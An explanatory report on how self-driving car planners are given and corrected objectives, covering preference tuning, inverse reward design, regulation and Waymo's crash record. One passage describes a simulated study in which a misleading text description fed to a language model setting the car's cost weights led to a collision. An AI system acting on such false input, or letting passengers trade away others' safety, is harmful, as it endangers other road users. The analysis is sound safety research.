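Many recent planners skip the separate reward model. Direct preference optimisation adjusts the planner so that it becomes more likely to produce the preferred trajectory and less likely to produce the rejected one, compared with a frozen copy of itself. The implied reward of a trajectory is

β × ln(new probability ÷ old probability)

where β controls how strongly the method resists moving away from the old planner. Putting this reward into the Bradley–Terry formula gives the training penalty. Before tuning, both rewards are zero and the formula gives each option a 50 per cent chance of being preferred. If β is 1 and tuning doubles the probability of the preferred trajectory and halves that of the other, the chance rises to 80 per cent.

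The results depend heavily on the pairs of trajectories used for training. According to *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, a survey by Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), developers build these pairs from safety rules, moments when a driver took over, or the choices of vision-language models (AI models that interpret images and text). The planner may learn little from a pair that does not involve a real trade-off. *Autoregressive End-to-End Planning with Time-Invariant Spatial Alignment and Multi-Objective Policy Refinement* (2025) used pairs in which the two trajectories differed mainly in one respect, such as time to collision. These pairs raised the NAVSIM score by about 0.2 points more than pairs of generally good and bad drives did.

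In *VL-DPO* (2026), Xu, Jerfel and colleagues of Waymo and Carnegie Mellon University asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to choose the best of 12 candidate trajectories in each scene. They paired its choice with each of the others, which gave 11 comparisons per scene, and tested the results against Waymo's human ratings.

| Training after the first stage | Rater feedback score |
|---|---|
| None | 7.29 |
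| Gemini's comparisons only | 7.44 |
| Imitating the trajectory that raters liked best | 7.84 |
| That imitation, plus human comparisons | 8.01 |
| That imitation, plus Gemini's comparisons | 8.16 |

This difference is not good evidence that Gemini judges driving better than people do. It may come from the number of comparisons, since Gemini supplied 11 per scene and the human ratings supplied three. The trajectories Gemini chose scored only about 1 per cent higher than the ones the planner had ranked most likely. The planner trained on human comparisons also stayed closer to the trajectory that raters liked best.

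Tuning can also move a planner towards a style that some people would not want near them. In *Finetuning Generative Trajectory Model with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Li, Ren and colleagues (2025), most of them at the carmaker Li Auto, made a planner more aggressive. They used moments when drivers took over from the software to find situations where style mattered, such as overtaking a slow vehicle through the opposite lane, and rewarded the planner for staying close to aggressive human driving there. Five professional annotators compared trajectories in 199 scenes without knowing which planner had produced them. They judged the tuned planner at least as good as the original at matching the aggressive style in 75 per cent of cases, and one tuned by ordinary imitation in 65 per cent.

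The researchers chose scenes where the original planner's driving was far from the intended style, which favoured the tuned versions. The annotators judged style, and the results for the tuned planners do not include a collision rate. The reward-tuned planner also produced less varied trajectories, so it has fewer alternatives when its first choice is unsuitable.

*Drive My Way* (2026) adapts a planner to individual drivers and tests whether software assigns the resulting drives to the right group of drivers, based on their past driving. A planner can pass this test and still not drive the way its owner wants, since participants in a simulator study by Basu and colleagues generally preferred a car that drove more cautiously than they did.

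### What raters of short clips cannot judge

Each clip shows a single attempt at a manoeuvre. If the manoeuvre causes a crash once in 10,000 attempts, clips of the other 9,999 look as safe as clips of a manoeuvre that never causes one. Raters can penalise a visible near miss, but they can't distinguish a crash risk of one in 10,000 from one in 10 million, and that difference matters a great deal to a fleet.

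Hindsight makes this worse, because Waymo's raters watch the whole scene and can check each trajectory against what other road users did next. Suppose a pedestrian steps out from in front of the delivery van in one scene in a thousand, and the car cannot tell in advance which one. Raters who know how each clip ends prefer the quick pass 999 times and the slow pass once. The Bradley–Terry model fits these answers by scoring the quick pass about 6.9 points higher. That gap would be the same whether the pedestrian was startled or killed, because each comparison records which drive was better but not by how much. Showing raters only the information the car had when it chose would help, as would estimating rare risks separately and adding a crash penalty.

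Other effects occur outside the clip. A five-second trajectory can end with the car stopped behind the van, and the rating will be the same whether the car then waits ten seconds or ten minutes. Other vehicles in Waymo's rating tool follow their recorded paths and do not react to the car, so if it cuts in front of someone who would have braked hard, the rater must imagine the braking and the queue behind it. Comfort is also difficult to judge on a screen, as "The Reasonable Crowd" found.

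### Changing the weights on request

Passengers can also express a judgement during the trip. *Language-Driven Cost Optimization for Autonomous Driving* (Martinez-Baselga, Mustafa and Alonso-Mora, June 2026) describes a system that changes a planner's weights in response to requests such as "I'm feeling dizzy". A language model sets each of six weights to a whole number up to 10 and can change the target speed. It then explains the new behaviour in everyday language, and the planner applies the change only after the passenger agrees.

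The six weights cover keeping to the path, keeping to the target speed, steering angle, steering rate, acceleration and collision risk. The planner also applies a very large penalty, which passengers cannot change, when the estimated chance of a collision exceeds 5 per cent. That is an enormous risk by the standards of real traffic. Below that threshold, only the adjustable weight on collision risk makes the planner prefer a safer trajectory.

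Raising the weight on speed can make the car take more risk, even if the weight on risk stays the same. When a passenger who had already mentioned being late said "We are very late, please be quick", the language model set the weights to 5 for risk and 9 for speed, with a target speed of 20 metres per second. For the dizzy passenger, both weights were 5. Collision risk therefore counted about 44 per cent less relative to speed for the late passenger. In a similar exchange, the passenger approved a description that included an assurance that the car would still be cautious about safety.

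In the tests, all simulated, this made very little difference. The late passenger's car took 10.0 seconds to merge into a lane of traffic, compared with 10.2 for the dizzy passenger's, because the surrounding traffic limited both. The effect on comfort was small and sometimes the opposite of what was intended. The car's average acceleration and steering rate were slightly higher while the passenger was dizzy than after the passenger recovered and asked it to drive normally.

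A more serious failure occurred when the researchers told the language model that the car had joined its new lane and "No immediate collision risk is present", although the car had not merged yet. With the resulting weights, the car hit another vehicle. Using a cautious description until the merge was complete prevented the collision. The car's sensors should determine whether another vehicle is in the way, and a text description should not be able to change how much weight the car gives to avoiding it.

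Passengers have the best claim to change the weights that mainly affect themselves. A passenger who feels sick can reasonably ask for gentler acceleration and accept a later arrival. The weight on collision risk is different because it also affects cyclists, pedestrians and people in other cars, who have no say in the request. Raising the weight on speed has the same effect as lowering the weight on risk, so a safer design would set a minimum ratio of the risk weight to each other weight, rather than lock the risk weight alone. Comfort needs such a limit too, because a car that gives smoothness too much weight may brake too gently for a pedestrian. Passengers could then adjust the weights freely within those limits, with the target speed capped at the legal limit.

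### Treating the written objective as evidence

Inverse reward design reinterprets an objective that someone has already written, whereas the methods above add human judgements to one. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) starts from the fact that a designer writes a reward with certain situations in mind and checks that it works there. The reward is therefore good evidence of what the designer wants in those situations but poor evidence of what they want in others.

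They assume that designers are more likely to write a reward if it produces driving that they value in the situations they tested. If w is the set of weights the designer really intends, then

P(written reward given w) ∝ exp(β × value, under w, of the driving that the written reward produces in testing)

Here ∝ means "is proportional to", and β measures how good the designer is at writing rewards. Applied to this formula, Bayes' rule, which updates probabilities using evidence, gives the probability of each possible w given the written reward.

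Suppose an engineer tunes a car on dry city streets and writes a reward that penalises passing too close to parked vehicles but has no term for water. The engineer may or may not care about clearance, and may or may not care about water, so there are four possible intentions. Each starts with a probability of 25 per cent and has a matching reward that the engineer could have written. Let β be 1, and let driving on the test streets be worth 2 points if it handles clearance as the engineer intends and 0 otherwise.

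Two of the four possible rewards make the car leave plenty of room. If clearance matters, each is exp(2), or about 7.4, times as likely to be written as either of the others. The probability of writing this reward is then 7.4 ÷ (7.4 + 7.4 + 1 + 1), or 44 per cent. If clearance doesn't matter, the probability is 1 ÷ 16.8, or 6 per cent.

| What the engineer really wants | Probability before | Probability after seeing the reward |
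|---|---|---|
| Clearance matters, water matters | 25% | 44% |
| Clearance matters, water does not | 25% | 44% |
| Clearance does not matter, water does | 25% | 6% |
| Neither matters | 25% | 6% |

The probability that clearance matters has risen from 50 to 88 per cent. The probability that water matters is still 50 per cent, because a penalty for water would not have changed the driving on dry streets.

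The car then reaches a flooded road. Driving through would save five minutes and score 5 points if water is harmless, but −100 if it is not. A detour scores 0. A car that takes the written reward literally gives water a weight of zero and drives in. A car that has made the inference above calculates an expected score of −47.5 for driving through, so it takes the detour.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used a more cautious rule, which chooses the option with the best worst case across the plausible rewards. The rule needs a common reference point for comparing rewards. Adding 1,000 points to every outcome under one reward does not change which option is best under that reward, but it can change which case is worst. Of the reference points they tried, typical behaviour in the training environment worked best.

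"Inverse Reward Design" tested the method on grid maps where a simulated robot had to reach a target. The designer had planned for dirt and grass, but the test maps also contained lava. The robot entered lava less often than one that followed the written reward literally, even in a harder version with raw sensor readings and no label for lava. Both robots did worse when a classifier first sorted the terrain into the known types. The literal robot did worse because the classifier sometimes labelled lava as the target. The other robot's inference became harder because it had to use a reward based on the raw readings to explain behaviour planned on the classifier's labels. In a car, misclassification could make the method fail completely, for example if the perception system labels a flood as wet road. The planner would then treat the flood as wet road, with no uncertainty about the objective.

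### Objections to acting on uncertainty

The method is limited to the candidate objectives that someone has included. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that it will not work well unless one of them is a reasonable approximation of the true objective. If the software can penalise only the area of water on the road, no candidate captures the difference between a wide puddle and a narrow torrent. But the requirement is less strict for avoiding danger than for driving well. To keep the car out of the flood, the worst-case rule needs only one plausible candidate that heavily penalises unfamiliar water, even if it does so for the wrong reason. Learned attributes, like those of Katz and colleagues, can widen the set of candidates, but they help only with things that appeared in the comparisons.

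The model also assumes that designers' errors are random, but real designers make systematic errors, such as the very small crash penalties that Knox and colleagues found in published reward functions. Inverse reward design handles some of these well. If the car hardly ever crashed in testing under either a small penalty or a large one, the designer's choice of a small penalty is weak evidence that they care little about crashes. The method is worse at handling errors that changed how the car drove in testing, because it treats that driving as roughly what the designer wanted.

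A car that avoids everything unfamiliar may be too timid to use. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that their robot would avoid a giant pot of gold as readily as lava. On a road, something unfamiliar is more likely to be a shallow puddle or a layer of leaves. Suppose we estimate from general knowledge that a puddle has a 1 per cent chance of being dangerous, and use the same scores as for the flood. Driving through is then worth 0.99 × 5 − 0.01 × 100, or about 4 points on average, but the worst-case rule still takes the detour. A rule based on the average would send the car through the puddle, but it depends on the 1 per cent estimate being right. The designer has to choose how cautious the rule should be, much as with the risk limits in a rulebook.

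The car could ask the designer follow-up questions instead of guessing, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect this to be key to using the method well. In simulated highway driving, *Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences* (2023) lets engineers trade the number of questions against performance by adjusting a threshold for asking. A simulated expert answered the questions, so the experiment did not include the time a person would take to reply, and a car moving at 30 metres per second travels 300 metres during a ten-second wait.

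The designer can answer many questions during development. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) describes a way to ask them, and Waymo's data already list flooded roads among the rare conditions worth collecting. Other questions come up on the road, where the car needs enough time to get an answer. On a city street at 15 metres per second, a car that responds in half a second and brakes at 4 metres per second squared stops in about 36 metres. If it sees a flooded road from 60 metres away, it can stop and send a picture to a remote operator. On a motorway, where stopping is itself dangerous, it may have to slow down and act on its best guess before anyone answers.

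## Who decides the trade-offs and how objectives are corrected

A passenger in a robotaxi wants a quick trip, a cyclist beside it wants room, and the drivers behind it don't want it to hold them up. Knox and colleagues list other stakeholders in a car's objective, including ride-hailing companies, manufacturers, regulators, local residents and society at large. They expect the right balance among these groups to differ between manufacturers, and even for the same car in regions with different driving cultures. A designer could write a separate objective for each place, or one objective that takes the place as an input. Either way, someone must decide how much each group counts, and more accurate measurement does not settle that.

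Suppose a robotaxi can pick up a passenger by stopping for a minute in a busy traffic lane, or it can use a bay 100 metres away, about a 75-second walk for the passenger. Stopping in the lane would delay twelve other drivers by an average of 30 seconds, or six minutes in total. If the objective weights every second of delay equally, the car uses the bay. If it weights other drivers' seconds at less than about a fifth of the passenger's, the car blocks the lane. People could agree on these times and still disagree about that ratio. They could also disagree about whether to count vehicles or people. If one of the twelve vehicles is a bus with 40 people aboard, counting people raises the total delay to about 25 minutes.

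The operator has a commercial reason to favour passengers, because they pay the fare and can switch to a competitor. People stuck behind the car lack that influence, although they may have more at stake. In early March 2026, a driverless Waymo car blocked an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin, according to thevergetoday.pages.dev (2026). The car may have failed to recognise the ambulance or to find a way out, so the incident does not show that its software prioritised passengers' time over the victims' lives. But a designer who consulted only passengers would miss this kind of harm.

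### Standards instead of formulas

Lawmakers could set some of these ratios themselves but have mostly avoided it. Lawyers distinguish rules, such as a speed limit, from standards, such as a duty to drive with due care. A rule sets the requirement in advance, while a standard leaves someone to work out later what it required in the circumstances.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires ministers to publish a Statement of Safety Principles. The principles must aim to make self-driving cars at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and British roads safer overall. Careful and competent driving is already the legal standard for people, as the Department for Transport's *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles* notes. It is a higher standard than average driving, because the average includes drunk and distracted drivers.

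The Department for Transport published a draft of the statement in June 2026 (*Automated vehicles*, 2026). Its ten principles include obeying traffic law and the Highway Code, behaving predictably, responding to hazards early and interacting safely with emergency services. Another is that cars should minimise risk to everyone and avoid any "disproportionate increase in risk" to one group of road users. The consultation closed on 9 September, according to CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026). Beyond the Vote (2026) reports that the government expects the full regulatory framework by late 2027.

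Some respondents wanted a numerical standard, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers have. The Department for Transport decided against one because British trials are too small to show whether a car meets it, and because collision figures become available only after the car has been allowed on the road. It chose instead to describe good driving by behaviours that an examiner can test. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a similar approach for automated lane keeping, with a benchmark driver skilled enough to enter training as a driving examiner.

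The draft does not rank its principles or mention journey time, so it leaves much of the delivery-van problem to the manufacturer. The Highway Code lets drivers cross a solid white line to pass a stationary vehicle if the road is clear. The manufacturer still has to decide how long the car should wait before crossing and how strong the evidence must be that the road is clear. The principles also leave out passengers' wellbeing, because the department expects other parts of the regulations to cover it.

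The United Nations has chosen almost the same standard. On 24 June 2026, its vehicle standards forum voted for a regulation that requires the safety of automated driving systems to be "at least equivalent to that of a competent and careful human driver". UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) called these the first global rules for such systems, but the regulation is not yet in force. According to a United Nations notice (2026) dated 30 July, it will take effect unless more than a fifth of the parties to the 1958 agreement behind it object within six months, so the earliest date is the end of January 2027. Parties can opt out by objecting or by saying they do not intend to apply the regulation, and the United States never joined the agreement.

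According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026), manufacturers must show that their systems pose no unreasonable risk. They do this with a safety case (a structured argument backed by evidence) and a management system for finding and handling risks. The authorities examine the safety case, but the manufacturer writes it and sets the weights or priorities of the car's objectives.

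Germany has come closer to setting a formula, but only for extreme cases. Its Road Traffic Act, amended in 2021 to allow driverless operation, requires driverless cars to have a system designed to avoid and reduce harm. If some harm is unavoidable, the system must take account of what is at stake and give human life the highest priority. If it must endanger one person or another, it may not weigh their lives by personal characteristics. A government ethics commission had recommended such a ban in 2017, including age and sex among those characteristics. The commission accepted programming cars to reduce the number of people hurt, but rejected sacrificing people who had no part in creating the danger.

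These provisions leave out probability, which matters in nearly every real decision. Giving life the highest priority does not determine whether a car should wreck a parked vehicle to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of killing someone. Strict rulebooks have the same problem. It is also unclear whether a cyclist's helmet counts as a personal characteristic. A helmet affects how badly a collision would injure the rider, but a car that steered towards cyclists with helmets would put them at greater risk because they had taken a precaution.

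The same German act is more useful for ordinary obstructions. If a car can continue only by breaking traffic law, it must put itself in a minimal-risk state and propose a manoeuvre to a "technical supervisor", a person who decides remotely whether to approve it. The car must refuse any manoeuvre from the supervisor that would endanger people. When the car is stuck behind the delivery van, a person therefore decides whether it may cross the line, instead of the software, but the people queuing behind have to wait for the decision.

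### Objectives as incomplete contracts

Economists and lawyers have long studied a similar problem in contracts. No contract covers everything that might happen, because the parties cannot foresee every case and some of what they care about is hard to describe or prove in court. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield argued in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) that reward functions are unavoidably incomplete for similar reasons.

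Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield use the example of a box-moving robot that breaks a vase. A human worker whose contract mentioned only boxes would walk round the vase, knowing that an employer or a judge would treat careful handling as part of the job. Law and custom fill the gap in the worker's contract, but the robot has only its reward function, which gives the vase no value. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore propose research on AI that can work out implied terms as people do. Inverse reward design makes a machine unsure about what its objective omits, and this proposal also suggests looking to law and custom for what is missing.

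The comparison works well for taxis. A passenger who asks to reach the station by nine does not mention ambulances, but has no valid complaint when the driver pulls over for one. The economics of contracts also suggests how to set incentives. If an employer rewards only what is easy to measure, workers neglect the rest, so a weaker reward can produce better work overall. An engineer who cannot measure courtesy might likewise reduce the reward for progress, so that the car gains less by pushing in.

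In an emergency, a self-driving car may have to act within a second, which is too little time to consult an institution such as a court, which may take years to interpret a contract. The time limit does not prevent the car from learning from institutions' past decisions beforehand. Human drivers also act in emergencies on a sense of what others expect that they formed earlier.

The contract analogy has weaknesses that would remain even if court rulings and recordings of driving were better guides. A worker may take care partly to avoid being sacked or sued, but these threats cannot deter a planner. Liability can affect its driving only through the company, which may change the software weeks later. Pedestrians, unlike the parties to a contract, never agreed to anything with the robotaxi company, so working out what the company and its passenger intended would not show how much risk pedestrians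 should bear.

The argument therefore applies best to slow decisions, such as where to stop for a passenger or whether to wait behind a van, when the car may have time to ask. In an emergency, the car can rely only on what its designers built in or trained it on, and any correction must come before or after the trip.

### Deciding when software is ready

Before releasing new software, Waymo tests each candidate against acceptance criteria that cover the vehicle, its driving and the operation around it. Waymo says it aims for an "absence of unreasonable risk", and a safety case explains why the evidence shows that this aim is met. The company judges collision avoidance partly against a model of an unimpaired driver who is watching the danger. This benchmark is closer to the British standard than the average driver would be.

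"Unreasonable" is also open to interpretation, so the acceptance criteria determine much of the trade-off between safety and the other objectives. The company sets these criteria, although it also commissions independent analysis of the process. Tests also depend on someone thinking of the right situations to include. Waymo's checks did not keep its August 2025 release from reaching the fleet, after which its cars began passing stopped school buses.

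Counting crashes cannot replace these tests, because a new release would already have been carrying passengers for some time before there was enough data to judge it. In the areas where Waymo operates, human drivers have about 0.21 serious-injury crashes per million miles. A new release would have to cover about 14 million miles without one before anyone could say with 95 per cent confidence that its rate was lower.

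Remote assistance can cover some situations that the tests miss. A Waymo car can contact a person for help in understanding an unusual scene, and Waymo says an outside audit found that the arrangement follows industry best practice. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, objects to calling such cars autonomous because of the people behind the scenes. Those people do help fill gaps in the objective, as with the hand signals discussed earlier. But when a car stops in a live lane to ask for help, other road users bear the consequences of its uncertainty, and a car that misreads a scene without detecting a problem won't ask at all.

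### Incident reports, recalls and permits

NHTSA's crash-reporting rule, in force since 2021, also covers self-driving cars. Its main purpose was to track defects and enforce recalls, according to *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund. Companies do not have to report how far their cars drive, and only Waymo volunteers its driverless mileage, so outsiders cannot calculate the other companies' crash rates.

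Blocking an ambulance or passing a stopped school bus rarely appears in these reports because it usually causes no collision. Regulators may learn of such failures from the police, school officials or people who film them. Failures that nobody films or complains about, such as a car habitually making pedestrians step back, can continue for much longer.

When a company finds a safety defect, American law requires it to notify NHTSA and provide a remedy. A recall of self-driving software usually means an over-the-air update instead of a visit to a garage. One update can correct an objective in thousands of cars within days, and the filing leaves a public record of what went wrong. A recall can also correct a deliberate trade-off, as it did with Tesla's rolling stops.

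Recalls still have serious limits, because they come after the failure and the fix may not work. Waymo, for example, needed a second recall for closed freeway lanes within months. A fix can also cause new problems, because changing one weight or priority affects every decision that depends on it.

Recalls also push objectives mostly toward caution, because the legal test is an unreasonable risk to safety, and a car that only delays traffic rarely meets it. Pressure to drive faster comes from passengers and from the company's need to complete more trips. A regulator can step in if that pressure makes the car dangerous, but other drivers who only lose half a minute behind it can't take their business elsewhere or count on a recall.

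A regulator can instead restrict where the cars drive. According to Sataua, California will keep its freeway ban until Waymo demonstrates that its cars detect and respond safely to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. Until then, the company may test on freeways only with specialists behind the wheel. The restriction works even if nobody yet knows which part of the software is at fault. Britain's act also provides for continuing checks, with penalties, independent investigations and an annual report on the performance of the whole self-driving fleet.

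### What Waymo's crash record measures

Waymo's cars injure people much less often than human drivers do, despite the failures that led to its recalls. By the end of June 2026, they had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo compares their crashes, regardless of fault, with those of human drivers in the same areas.

| Outcome | Waymo crashes per million miles | Human benchmark per million miles | Reduction |
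|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |

Over that distance, the difference comes to about 841 fewer injury crashes. Crashes that injured pedestrians fell by 93 per cent, those that injured cyclists by 86 per cent and those that injured motorcyclists by 82 per cent, so on these figures Waymo has not protected its passengers at the expense of people outside. Rear-end crashes fell by only 48 per cent and now make up almost half of the remaining injury crashes.

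The Waymo figures come from the company's reports to NHTSA. The benchmark comes from police records and mileage estimates for passenger vehicles in the same counties, excluding freeway driving. Waymo weights the benchmark toward the parts of each city where its cars drive most, because dense districts have more crashes. It also counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes. A collision between two human drivers adds two vehicles to the benchmark, since the benchmark mileage includes both cars, while a collision with a Waymo car usually adds one to Waymo's total.

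The injury benchmark also includes an allowance for the 32 per cent of human injury crashes that go unreported to the police. Without it, the benchmark would fall to about 2.6 per million miles and the reduction to about 74 per cent. The allowance is reasonable because Waymo must report even minor injuries, but the national estimate may not fit every city.

IIHS reached a similar result for injuries with a different method. Its researchers took crash reports from 2021 to 2024, removed duplicates and events that were not real crashes, and judged which of the rest a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Of 736 crashes, 22 per cent met this standard. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo had 68 per cent fewer police-reportable crashes and 81 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers.

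The overall figure depends on the researchers' judgement about which crashes to count. They included 64 driverless Waymo crashes, and if they had included 20 more, the reduction would have been about 58 per cent. Results also varied by city, with 76 per cent fewer crashes in Phoenix, 35 per cent fewer in San Francisco and 4 per cent more in Austin, where the sample was small. IIHS did the analysis independently but relied on Waymo's crash reports and mileage.

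Insurance claims don't depend on what people report to the police. The Department for Transport cites a study, also based on Waymo data, that found 92 per cent fewer bodily injury claims over 25.3 million miles. According to Waymo, the reduction was still 90 per cent when compared with recent car models, so better safety equipment in newer vehicles explains little of the difference.

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) notes that robotaxis often drive empty, which may also bias the comparison because fewer people are aboard to injure. This probably explains only part of the gap, because airbag deployments fell by as much as injury crashes and do not depend on whether anyone is in the Waymo car.

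The record is therefore strong evidence that a car can have an incomplete objective and still injure far fewer people than human drivers do. Good sensors and constant attention prevent many crashes in situations where nobody would dispute what the car should do, so we can learn little from the figures about how good the objective is in harder cases. The figures also exclude the school buses that Waymo's cars passed without hitting anyone and the time that other people spent behind the cars.

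They also omit freeways, where the incidents that led to California's ban happened. Waymo does not report deaths separately because it has not driven far enough. At the American average of a little over one death per 100 million miles, human drivers would have had only about three deaths over the same distance. Reimer adds, in Sataua's article, that the software keeps changing, so the totals cover many past versions as well as the current one. Each correction to the objective therefore makes data from older miles slightly less useful for judging the current software.

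The comparison also does not directly test the British standard. The draft principles require comparisons with unimpaired, attentive and law-abiding drivers, while Waymo's benchmark includes all drivers. Nobody knows how many miles such careful drivers cover, so Waymo cannot calculate their crash rate. But Waymo's injury rate would be worse than theirs only if they crashed less than about 18 per cent as often as the average driver.

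Some critics want a stricter standard than "safer than humans". Streetsblog USA's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) calls that standard better than nothing but still unlivable, and Reimer thinks robotaxis must be "magnitudes safer" if they are to expand. The Department for Transport rejected a higher standard partly because it would delay the cars and the lives they might save. On Waymo's figures, cars twice as safe would have prevented about 91 more injury crashes over the same miles. Keeping the existing cars off the road until they were that safe would have led to 841 more injury crashes, if people had driven those miles instead. This comparison favours early release for a car with Waymo's record, but not for one that is only slightly better than the average driver, or whose crash rate nobody can calculate because its operator does not publish its mileage.
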